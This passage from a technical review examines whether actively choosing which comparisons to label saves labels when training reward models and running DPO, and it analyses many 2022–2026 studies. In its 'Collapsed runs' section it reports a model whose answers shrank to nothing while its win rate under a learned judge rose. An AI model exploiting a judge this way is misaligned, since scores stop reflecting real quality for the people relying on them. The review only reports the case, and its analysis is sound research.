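where U is the information gain estimated from an ensemble and H rewards prompts that differ from those already chosen (a prompt here is the Reddit post). The language model represents each prompt by its last-layer embedding. The part of H that matters for ranking is

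log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

Here D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so it is large in sparse regions. The count n(x) is the number of chosen prompts closer to x than that neighbour. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and d is nominally the number of dimensions.

Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and d to 1. With these values, the first labelled neighbour lowers a comparison's total score by 0.01 and the second lowers it by another 0.005. Ten neighbours give a total reduction of about 0.03. A comparison can still be chosen if its estimated information gain is high enough to offset the penalty. The algorithm updates the counts after every choice, which takes little computation, and keeps U fixed until the batch is complete.

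H comes from a formula for estimating entropy, which measures how widely the chosen prompts spread over the embedding space. The formula divides by d, the number of embedding dimensions, but using the true number, which is in the thousands, would make the neighbour count almost irrelevant. Melo and colleagues tried values of d from 0.5 to 4,096 and found that small ones often worked better. With d set to 1, H is better understood as a tuned penalty for repetition.

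The ensemble consists of small networks on top of a 7-billion-parameter language model whose weights stay fixed. All members therefore receive the same embeddings, so their uncertainty estimates leave out anything the embeddings don't represent. Each experiment ran for 75 batches, or about 24,000 labels, with five seeds. The measure of success was the log-likelihood of held-out human answers.

| Test set | Fewer labels than random selection | Gain |
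|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 7-billion-parameter model | 33% | 1.5 |
| Reddit summaries, 70-billion-parameter model | 32% | 1.5 |
| Reddit summaries, 140-billion-parameter model | 31% | 1.4 |
| News summaries, 7-billion-parameter model | 68% | 3.1 |

Information gain without the variety term again did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries at any of the three sizes, but it did help on news summaries. Since all the training labels came from Reddit, the larger gain on news may reflect better coverage of unusual prompts, which matter more when the test uses a different kind of text. Similarly, in the lopsided pool described earlier, labels on the rare feature helped little on typical pairs and much more elsewhere.

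The gain of 1.5 on Reddit is also below the limit of 1.85 calculated from 73% agreement between labelers. The comparison is rough because that limit applies to an even pool, and this pool is uneven. But it suggests that BAL-PM may already have achieved a good part of the possible saving.

BAL-PM learned more slowly when Melo and colleagues removed either the information gain term or the variety term. It also did much worse when they replaced information gain with total uncertainty, which supports the explanation that uneven noise skewed uncertainty sampling. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was therefore useful even though all ensemble members shared one pretrained model, which may weaken the signal.

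Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the original negative result. For each label, Gleave and Irving drew 16 new random comparisons from a pool with 14,000 posts, so the same post rarely appeared twice among the candidates. Their algorithm could still return to a post later, but it couldn't fill a batch with near copies of one comparison as easily as an algorithm that ranks the entire pool. Drawing so few candidates may have reduced redundancy while also limiting how informative the chosen comparison could be.

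The reported savings also leave out the 33,083 labelled comparisons that Melo and colleagues used as a validation set to choose BAL-PM's settings and decide when to stop training. This is more than the 24,000 labels that the algorithm collected. A team starting a new task would need settings that carry over from earlier tasks, or would have to use labels for tuning. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the variety term can also favour meaningless prompts if their embeddings are widely scattered.

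### More recent measurements

Noise may distort the disagreement between ensemble members as well as total uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that ensemble estimates are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only if aleatoric uncertainty is zero. In the experiments accompanying the proof, these estimates became nearly useless on ambiguous questions. The work concerns question answering, and the estimates may still work elsewhere without a guarantee. But people disagree about summaries so often that reward models are far from the noiseless case.

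*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models:

- Twenty small networks receive embeddings from one fixed language model.
- Eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of a language model, each produce a separate reward model.
- Dropout acts on the final embedding of a model trained with direct preference optimization.
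- A single linear layer on fixed embeddings has a normal distribution over its weights, obtained by Laplace approximation.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons for reward models. They used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though only up to 4 billion for the adapters and dropout. Their main score credits confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two answers' rewards don't overlap.

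The linear layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the small networks on one dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

The calibration results in *RewardUQ* look good. The average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was usually below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the upper and lower bounds was usually below 0.04. However, the error for the bounds counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so very wide bounds easily get a low error. It also averages over groups of comparisons, so errors on individual pairs can cancel, as in the example with the two halves.

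Intervals for individual rewards can also exaggerate the uncertainty about a comparison. Suppose three ensemble members score answer A at 1, 2 and 3 and answer B at 0, 1 and 2. Every member scores A 1 point higher, so all three predict the same preference. But each answer's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. With intervals of ±2 standard deviations, which *RewardUQ* uses for ensembles, the possible difference runs from −3 to 5 and the probability of preferring A from 0.05 to 0.99. The members differ only by a constant added to both rewards, which, as noted earlier, the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined. Both *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues discourage such shifts with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by measuring the variance of the predicted preference instead of the rewards.

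The linear layer's uncertainty estimate doesn't rely on disagreement between models, so ensemble members with too little diversity can't distort it. In the exact Laplace approximation, each labelled comparison adds its feature difference to a matrix with weight p(1 − p), as in the Fisher information described earlier. *RewardUQ* omits this weight to save computation. For given embeddings, the uncertainty then depends only on which comparisons have labels, not on the answers. Much like the variety term in BAL-PM, it measures how well the labels cover the embedding space, but it can miss distinctions that the embeddings don't represent.

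*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether any of the methods would reduce the number of labels needed. It does find that the two methods with fixed embeddings improve considerably when they start from a language model already fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Such embeddings make the uncertainty estimates more useful, but the reward model may then have much less to learn from a few thousand new labels, however carefully an algorithm chooses them.

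## Pretrained representations and the strength of random data

Pretraining teaches a language model a lot about text, so its embeddings may already separate polite answers from rude ones and accurate summaries from inaccurate ones before anyone labels a comparison. Training a reward model then mostly means learning which of these distinctions people care about, and a small random sample of comparisons might be enough for that. If so, random selection already works well, and active selection saves few labels.

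### What good features change

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *SparseRM* that a reward model can be trained with few labels. They leave the language model unchanged and add a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They count how often each direction is active in preferred and in rejected answers, then keep the 128 directions most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. A small network then computes an answer's reward from 256 numbers, which measure how strongly the answer's internal vector points in each of these directions.

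With 1,000 training comparisons per task and a 9-billion-parameter language model, this reward model was the most accurate of five on truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. It had 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the other four, which fine-tuned the language model itself, had 39 to 108 million. Pretraining had evidently encoded most of the information these tasks required. But the tasks involve fairly clear distinctions, such as true against false answers, and Liu and colleagues did not compare ways of choosing which comparisons to label.

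Pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed without reducing the relative advantage of choosing them actively. If it cuts the relevant features in an even pool from 1,000 to 10, active and random selection both need a hundredth as many labels, and the ratio between them stays the same.

Knowing something about the reward in advance can even increase the gain. In the circle example, suppose both methods start with the user's direction narrowed to an arc of 45 degrees and have to reduce it to 11.25 degrees. Halving the arc each time takes two labels. Random selection needs about 27, because three quarters of random lines miss even the initial 45-degree arc. The gain is more than 13, compared with 6.2 when both methods start from the whole circle.

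Good features therefore make random selection hard to beat only if the random pairs also cover the relevant features fairly evenly, so that nearly every label is informative. This is plausible for text, because two answers to the same question usually differ in clarity, completeness and tone at once.

A low total can also leave too few comparisons for active selection to help much, because an algorithm needs some labels before its scores are informative. If it has to choose its first 128 comparisons at random, and random selection reaches the target with 200, active selection can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 200/128, or about 1.6. If random selection needs 10,000 labels, the same random start barely limits the gain.

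### Random selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues attribute their negative result to strong pretraining. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in three settings, though not every model in every setting. The harmlessness and helpfulness settings used a preference dataset from Anthropic, and the general instruction-following setting used UltraFeedback. Each setting had 10,000 examples. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran 625 steps of online DPO with three random seeds.

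The researchers used models instead of human labelers as judges. They included DeBERTa, a reward model, as a weak judge. Skywork, with 8 billion parameters, was a stronger one, and Beaver specialised in safety. They also used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each experiment's judge also determined the win rate, the share of prompts on which it preferred the trained model's answer to one from the model before online DPO.

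DPO defines an implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

r̂(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the current language model, π₀ is the model at the start of online DPO, and β is a constant. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable. The active method measures uncertainty about a prompt by the entropy of the model's answers and ranks pairs of answers by the difference in their r̂. The table shows some of the contrasting results.

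| Setting | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 0.609 | 0.615 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 0.549 | 0.759 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 0.925 | 0.720 |
| Instruction following | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 0.426 | 0.615 |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 |

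Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of setting, model and judge, though some of the differences are well within the variation between seeds. With the GPT-5 judges, it had the higher rate in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The 19-point difference, in the first row, is hard to attribute to chance because the standard deviation across seeds was only about one point for each method.

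The large loss with GPT-5 points to a poor acquisition function, as well as or instead of a pool in which every pair is equally good. Strong pretraining doesn't explain a loss of this size, because if the model learned the same thing from most pairs, the choice of pairs would hardly matter and the two methods should tie. A selector can do much worse than random only if comparisons differ in value and it tends to pick the less valuable ones.

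There are reasons to expect this acquisition function to do poorly. The entropy of a model's answers measures how varied they are, rather than uncertainty about the reward. Answers to a request for a poem have high entropy even if the model's implicit reward already ranks poems correctly. The entropy estimate also sums log-probabilities over a whole answer, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. The second step, as noted earlier, favours pairs with predictable labels.

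The 20.2-fold increase in time per cycle, from 9 to 181 seconds, matters when a program supplies the labels. But if people supply them in batches of 64, the extra time is less than three seconds per label, which is negligible next to the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allowed for a human comparison. The extra computing time would then be a poor reason to reject a method that saved even a few percent of human labels.

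### Collapsed runs

Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, because a model can score well with a judge while losing its general abilities. When they trained Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, for example, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 0.70.

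On harmlessness, active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from such collapses. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa with random selection, but changed by less than half a point under either judge with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance when training is fragile, although they state in their abstract that it did not reduce collapse or variance significantly more than random selection.

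The abstract's more cautious interpretation fits the full results better. The accuracy changes under random selection had standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1 points, about what one collapsed run in three would produce. Reading the other results the same way gives six collapsed runs under random selection and three under active selection, out of 81 each. Random selection had three collapses on harmlessness and active selection had none, while each had three on instruction following. With so few collapses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

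These experiments also test only one active method, which does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. They compare models at the end of training, after roughly 10,000 labels, so they could miss an advantage that was large after the first few hundred. Oh and colleagues did not vary the strength of pretraining on its own. Their four models differ in size and quality, but also in architecture and training data, and none had weak pretraining by the standards of a few years earlier. The experiments leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

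### The same method with fewer labels

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that Oh and colleagues adapted, and reported that it raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points. The experiments used two older language models of about 800 million parameters. For one, the task was to complete film reviews positively, and for the other, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results.

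In each round, the algorithm drew a few thousand prompts, generated two answers to each, and labelled the 128 highest-scoring pairs. It then trained the original model again on all the labels collected so far. Each experiment used nine seeds. The table gives win rates against the initial model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit. "Margin" means choosing the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, and "entropy and margin" is the two-step version.

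| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
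| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The methods barely differ at 128 labels because the first batch is chosen before any training. At that point π equals π₀, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero and the rewards can't guide the choice.

On reviews, margin selection reached a win rate of 0.82 with 256 labels. By interpolation, random selection would need about 450 labels to match it, a gain of about 1.75. At a win rate of 0.87, the gain is about 1.4. On summaries, margin selection with 256 labels matched random selection with 512, but this apparent gain of 2 is very uncertain because random selection's win rate changes little with more labels, relative to standard errors of about one point.

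Entropy alone did little better than random selection, and adding it to the margin didn't help consistently. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using the margin alone. Oh and colleagues tested the two-step version, so their results don't directly show how the margin alone would perform with newer models.

Muldrew and colleagues argue that choosing the most predictable pairs helps because some confident predictions turn out to be wrong, and the labels for those pairs cause large updates. They found many confident errors among the pairs that this rule selected.

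But the size of the update can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the implicit reward gives one answer a 90% chance of winning. The label's weight in the gradient is then 0.1 if the judge picks that answer and 0.9 if it picks the other. If such predictions are right 90% of the time, the average weight is 0.18. If they are right only half the time, it is 0.5, the same as for a pair to which the model gives even odds. Confident pairs would have a higher average weight than even ones only if the model were wrong about most of them.

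The benefit probably comes from the other factor in the gradient, which depends on how the two answers differ. Answers with very different implicit rewards are likely to differ in many other ways, much like robot paths with a large feature difference. Early in training, when confident predictions are often wrong, choosing these pairs provides large differences without lowering the weight much. Once the predictions become reliable, the weight drops and the rule starts to select pairs from which the model can learn little.

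An early advantage that fades as labels accumulate would reconcile the two studies. On reviews, margin selection's lead shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768, though win rates near 0.90 also leave less room for a difference. Oh and colleagues trained with more than ten times as many labels, by which point an early advantage would have faded. Their models also had stronger pretraining, which fits their explanation, but the training procedure, tasks and judges differed too, so the comparison can't show which change removed the gain.

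### A linear head on fixed embeddings

Good pretrained features could also make active selection easier. If the last-layer embedding Φ(x, y) contains what people care about, the reward can be a weighted sum of its entries:

r(x, y) = w · Φ(x, y)

This is the robot model with learned features instead of hand-designed ones. Only the weights w, called a linear head, have to be learned from labels, and their posterior is again easy to approximate. For an embedding of 2,000 numbers, the covariance matrix has 4 million entries, which is easy to store and update.

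The match with the robot setting is incomplete. After 1,000 labels, the comparisons give no information about at least half of the 2,000 directions, so the prior alone determines the weights along them. The algorithm also can't construct arbitrary feature differences, because it has to choose among answers that a language model has written.

Shen and colleagues tested a similar model. They passed fixed embeddings from language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters through a small network with three hidden layers and used the last hidden layer as the features. They retrained the whole network after each batch, so the features could change, but computed the information in each comparison as though only the output layer's weights were unknown.

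At each step, the algorithm could choose from 20,000 comparisons and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. Finding the batch with the largest determinant of the Fisher information is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start from the total information I that the whole pool would provide, and calculate how much the determinant would fall if one pair counted slightly less. Apart from a constant factor, the result for a pair with feature difference ψ and predicted probability p is

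p(1 − p) ψᵀ I⁻¹ ψ

The algorithm selects the pairs with the highest scores, which favours features that few other pairs cover. If a pool contains k identical pairs, each scores at most 1/k, because the other copies already provide the same information. In a pool of 100 nearly even comparisons, 95 concerning only feature 1 and five concerning only feature 2, each common pair scores 1/95 and each rare pair 1/5. The algorithm would therefore select the five rare pairs first. Another version also counts information from earlier labels, which makes it less likely to return to a feature it has already covered.

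Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, with five seeds. Another reward model supplied the labels. The researchers judged each method by how well its reward model ranked 500 answers to the same prompt and by the quality of its top-ranked answer. The two versions of D-optimal design did best and varied least between runs.

Shen and colleagues' approach outperformed several selection rules, including uncertainty sampling, a Bayesian method that estimates information gain for whole batches, and the margin rule that Muldrew and colleagues recommend, applied here to an explicit reward model. Smaller batches improved the results of D-optimal design, and retraining the small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. Shen and colleagues conjecture that their approach works because the embeddings are already close to linear features,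 so strong pretraining may make the classical methods usable.

Zhao and Jun trained a linear head on fixed embeddings from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Their rule for choosing which pairs to label subtracts the estimated reward difference from the uncertainty about it. They compared this rule with random selection and four other methods on Anthropic's human comparisons, labelling 50 pairs at a time and averaging results over 50 runs with different splits into training and test data. The model trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out preferences best throughout.

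The other curves help explain why. D-optimal design did well at first but improved little later, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the new rule. At the start, most preferences are unknown, so covering many features helps. Later, the answers for many pairs are already predictable, and more labels on them are wasted. Zhao and Jun attribute the late weakness of D-optimal design to its not using the answers. Their formula for it does include p(1 − p), which depends on the answers through the fitted weights, but this factor changes little unless p is far from 1/2.

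They also used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, then scored the choices with two larger reward models. They measured improvement as the difference between two methods' scores, divided by the weaker method's gain over a random answer. If a random answer scores 0 on average, the baseline's choice 2.0 and the new rule's choice 2.2, the improvement is 10%. The new rule scored higher than all five alternatives, including random selection of labels, at three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

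Another test used 100 artificial comparisons described by 15 features. Sixty had a clear winner, and their feature differences pointed in many directions. The other 40 were close, and their feature differences pointed in almost the same direction. Uncertainty sampling put most of its labels on the close pairs and left many of the clear ones uncertain. The experimental-design version of Zhao and Jun's method settled the most pairs after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, partly because the test counts a pair as settled by nearly the same criterion that the method is designed to satisfy.

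Both studies show their advantage over random selection in curves or bar charts, but neither reports it as a ratio of labels. The gain of about 1.5 that Melo and colleagues found on Reddit summaries also came from small networks on fixed embeddings. Fixed embeddings make it practical to compute useful scores, but they have not produced gains as large as those in the robot simulations, and they don't make people's answers more consistent.

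### Evidence that pretraining helps selection

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Oh and colleagues. They studied classification with ambiguous training data. For example, a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles could learn to sort by either colour or shape, and a labelled blue square would show which is intended. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling than with random selection. Models without pretraining did no better with uncertainty sampling, and sometimes did worse.

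Tamkin and colleagues trace the gain to examples with unusual attributes, such as rare product categories or atypical backgrounds. A linear boundary can separate these attributes much more easily in the pretrained models' representations. Without such a representation, a model may be uncertain about such an example for no useful reason, or not uncertain about it at all.

The gain also depends on how rare the informative examples are. If one example in 20 combines colour and shape in a new way, random selection needs 20 labels on average to find the first, while a good selector can find it immediately. If half the examples do, random selection needs only two. Pretraining can help the selector recognise such examples, but it doesn't make them rarer in the pool.

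Preference data may have fewer examples of this kind. A blue square has a definite correct label, so one answer can rule out a whole interpretation. Labelers are likely to disagree on a comparison that would show whether people prefer brevity to completeness, so settling the same kind of ambiguity takes many answers. Ordinary pairs of summaries also often differ in length and coverage, whereas the training data in the coloured-shapes example never separates colour from shape. So both studies can be right about their own settings.

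The results of Melo and colleagues are a rough test of whether active learning gains less when the pretrained model is stronger. On Reddit summaries, the share of labels it saved fell only from 33% to 31% as the language model grew from 7 to 140 billion parameters. If stronger representations made random selection sufficient, a twentyfold increase in size should probably have reduced the saving by more. But size is only a proxy for representation quality, and even the smallest model may already have encoded most of what matters in a summary.

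A more direct experiment would fit linear heads to embeddings from successive pretraining checkpoints of one language model, keeping the comparisons and the selection rule fixed. If Oh and colleagues' explanation is right, the gain from active learning should shrink as pretraining proceeds. Tamkin and colleagues' results suggest that it would grow, at least until the embeddings separate the rare but informative comparisons from the rest.

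## How much candidate completions differ

Good embeddings can help a selector identify an informative comparison, but only if the candidate pool contains one. A robot planner can search for two trajectories that differ in exactly the feature whose effect on reward is uncertain. With text, the selector usually chooses from a fixed dataset, as in the experiments of Gleave and Irving and of Zhao and Jun, or from a few samples of one language model, as in those of Asghari and colleagues. If the candidates are all very similar, even perfect uncertainty estimates can do little to improve the selection.

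### Constructing comparisons from text

A planner can adjust a robot's controls gradually because they are numbers. A text is a sequence of words, and most small changes to its embedding correspond to no text. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) represents the items a person might compare as points in a space and looks for pairs whose answers would be informative and reliable. Some of its experiments use a continuous space, but for text summaries it restricts the method to a list of allowed pairs.

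An engineer could instead ask a language model to write the pair, for example two summaries that give the same facts in 30 words and in 60. This works only if the engineer can describe the uncertain feature in words, which is usually not possible for a direction in an embedding of 2,000 numbers. Rewriting a summary to change one feature also tends to change others. If one summary is both shorter and less accurate than the other, the engineer can't tell from a single label which difference decided the choice.

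### What similarity costs

The Fisher information of a comparison grows with the square of the feature difference between the two completions. As long as the choice stays close to even, dividing that difference by ten divides the information by a hundred, so a hundred labels on the more similar pairs provide about as much information as one label on the original pair.

Learning which of two particular answers is better also takes more labels when their rewards are close. In the earlier robot example, a label provided about 0.007 bits when the two items' rewards differed by 0.2 and either item was equally likely to be the better one. At a gap of 2, a person picks the better answer 88% of the time, and the label provides about 0.47 bits, or 66 times as much.

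Different answers can have similar rewards. For example, a short summary and a longer, more complete one may be equally good. A label comparing them provides little information about which is better, but it can provide a lot about how people weigh length against coverage, because the summaries differ greatly in both. A label comparing two near copies provides almost no information about either question.

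Similarity between completions reduces the gain from active selection when it makes the candidate pairs more equally useful to label. This happens when no unusual pair is left to find, or when smaller reward gaps make the answers to all comparisons about equally unpredictable. In the earlier noise calculation, reducing the spread of reward gaps from 5 to 1 lowered the largest possible gain from 3.3 to 1.2. Similarity can also leave the gain unchanged. If every feature difference in a pool of nearly even choices shrank tenfold, random and active selection would both need about a hundred times as many labels, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

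### Sixteen samples from one model

Asghari and colleagues give examples of the most and least informative pairs among 16 responses to the same prompt, as ranked by ensemble disagreement. One prompt asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables and fruit is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." Only a label on the second pair can give the reward model information about the correct classification.

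The other prompt asks for the main reason an article gives for a 1933 US order against hoarding gold. The least informative pair is two almost identical sentences. The most informative pair is two longer responses that reach the same conclusion but support it differently. One explains how the gold standard limited the money supply, and the other quotes the article and cites a rule on gold reserves. A label for the second pair would mainly show which kind of explanation people prefer.

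Asghari and colleagues describe these examples as simple and extreme, and they chose the pairs using the reward model's initial parameters. The ensemble was then still a set of randomly initialized networks on top of pretrained embeddings, so its disagreement probably reflects little more than how far apart the embeddings are. A rule that picked the two most different responses might have found much the same pairs. The two rules should pick different pairs later, because training on labels can remove the ensemble's disagreement about two very different responses.

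To get varied candidates, Asghari and colleagues sample each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's five most probable options. When they evaluate the model, they always take the most probable token. Random sampling varies the wording, but it can't produce answers that have almost no probability under the model.

### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training, which turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, makes the model's answers to a given prompt more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this by sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code and creative writing. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

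Semantic diversity, measured as the average cosine distance between the answers' sentence embeddings (0 if all the embeddings are the same), fell from 0.32 for the pretrained model to 0.12 for the version trained to reason before answering and 0.11 for the version trained to answer directly. By another measure, the 16 answers contained about 3.4 distinct meanings before post-training and 1.8 after.

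Much of the semantic diversity was lost before any training on preferences. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, removed 62% of the original diversity in the reasoning version and 38% in the direct version. DPO then removed another 4% and 23%. Models trained with reinforcement learning without either of these stages kept 93% on average. The first comparisons in a preference-learning project may therefore come from a model whose completions already vary less.

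These figures allow a rough estimate of how many more labels are needed. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two answers is twice their cosine distance, so a fall in cosine distance from 0.32 to 0.12 means the average squared distance shrank by a factor of 2.7. If the reward were a weighted sum of these embeddings and most choices were nearly even, a random label would provide about 2.7 times less information. This loss is substantial but far smaller than the hundredfold loss in the example above. A reward model uses different embeddings, so the true factor could be larger or smaller.

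The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. In creative writing, the reasoning version's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of variety in vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Post-training should therefore make pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." more common.

Some of the narrowing comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute less than 10% of the lost diversity to correct answers becoming more alike on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Removing errors makes the model better, but it also removes easy and instructive comparisons between right and wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 8.5 of 16 answers were correct on average before post-training and about 15 afterwards. If every problem matched the average, the share of random pairs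 with one right and one wrong answer would fall from 53% to 12.5%.

Repeated preference training can make the narrowing worse, because each round draws its candidates from the previous round's model. *DIVE* (2025) tries to counter this by sampling more answers per question and keeping answers from all earlier rounds in the candidate pool. Extra samples help only if the current model still occasionally produces different answers, but keeping old answers can restore some that it no longer gives.

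### ActiveUltraFeedback: candidates from thirty models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 openly available language models from 12 families each wrote one response to every prompt. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and each received a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. The 30 responses formed 435 possible pairs per prompt.

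An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted the reward of each response from the embeddings of an existing 4-billion-parameter reward model, which stayed fixed. The average prediction, plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, gave an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The algorithm then chose one pair of responses per prompt, and a 235-billion-parameter language model scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average counted as preferred. The ensemble trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

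Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules that favour a large predicted gap in quality:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response between its two bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible difference, measured from the upper bound of one response to the lower bound of the other.

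Suppose response A has a reward between 1.5 and 2.5, B between −1.5 and −0.5, and C between −2.5 and 2.5. DeltaUCB compares A with C because their rewards could differ by as much as 5, even though B has a lower predicted reward than C. InfoMax, an existing rule, selects the pair with the widest range of possible preference probabilities, which is B and C.

For each rule, Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO on the roughly 60,000 comparisons and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. They also trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark used in *RewardUQ*. The table shows the improvement over the starting model and the average gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

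| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gap in scores | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four against one of the others | 4 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
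| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling looks for two good responses, so it usually compares answers of similar quality. Like InfoMax, it did worse than random selection when used with DPO.

The paper claims equal or better results with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. This fits the DPO experiments, where 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 chosen at random, a gain of at least sixfold. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match the full dataset, a gain of only 1.5-fold.

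The large gain with DPO probably has little to do with more informative labels. The rule that always pairs the larger Qwen3 model with the smaller one had the highest DPO score, yet it uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better. DPO seems to benefit from training on a good response and a clearly worse one, even when the label is predictable. A reward model depends more directly on the information in labels across many kinds of response, and the fixed Qwen3 pairs did far worse than random pairs for reward modeling.

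The advantage for reward models is also uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds and found average improvements of 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random selection. The DPO improvements were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the 0.046 from random selection. The scores in the table may be higher partly because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and chose the best using the same benchmarks. Random selection doesn't use the ensemble, so it had none of these settings to tune. On three other sets of prompts, DeltaUCB's reward model scored 0.023 to 0.039 higher than random selection's, but these were single runs.

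The DPO result also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, another method that trains directly on preferences, the improvement on the full dataset was 0.166 with random selection, 0.181 with DRTS and 0.175 with DeltaUCB. Repeated SimPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.015, so these differences could be due to chance. Random selection with SimPO beat both active rules with DPO. The active rules still reached their best results with fewer comparisons.

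Human labels might change these results because people are less consistent than the judge, which should give the same answer whenever it sees the same pair. Pairs with large quality gaps would then have an extra advantage for DPO, since people make fewer mistakes on them. The time needed to generate the candidates would matter less, because 60,000 human comparisons at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours of work, whereas Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU hours for generating all the responses.

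### Too uniform or too rich

Researchers have given two seemingly contradictory explanations for the small gains. Gleave and Irving suggest that the comparisons in their pool may all have been similarly informative, which could happen if the summaries were too uniform. Oh and colleagues propose that a model's own responses form such a rich pool that random pairs are enough. In both explanations, the best comparison is only slightly more informative than an average one, but they differ on how informative the average comparison is.

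A simple example shows both effects. Suppose a label comparing two answers with different meanings gives 10 units of information, and a label comparing two with the same meaning gives 1. Random selection labels two random samples from the model. A perfect selector labels two answers with different meanings whenever the pool contains them. The table shows the average information from a random label and the perfect selector's gain over random selection with pools of 16 and 64 samples.

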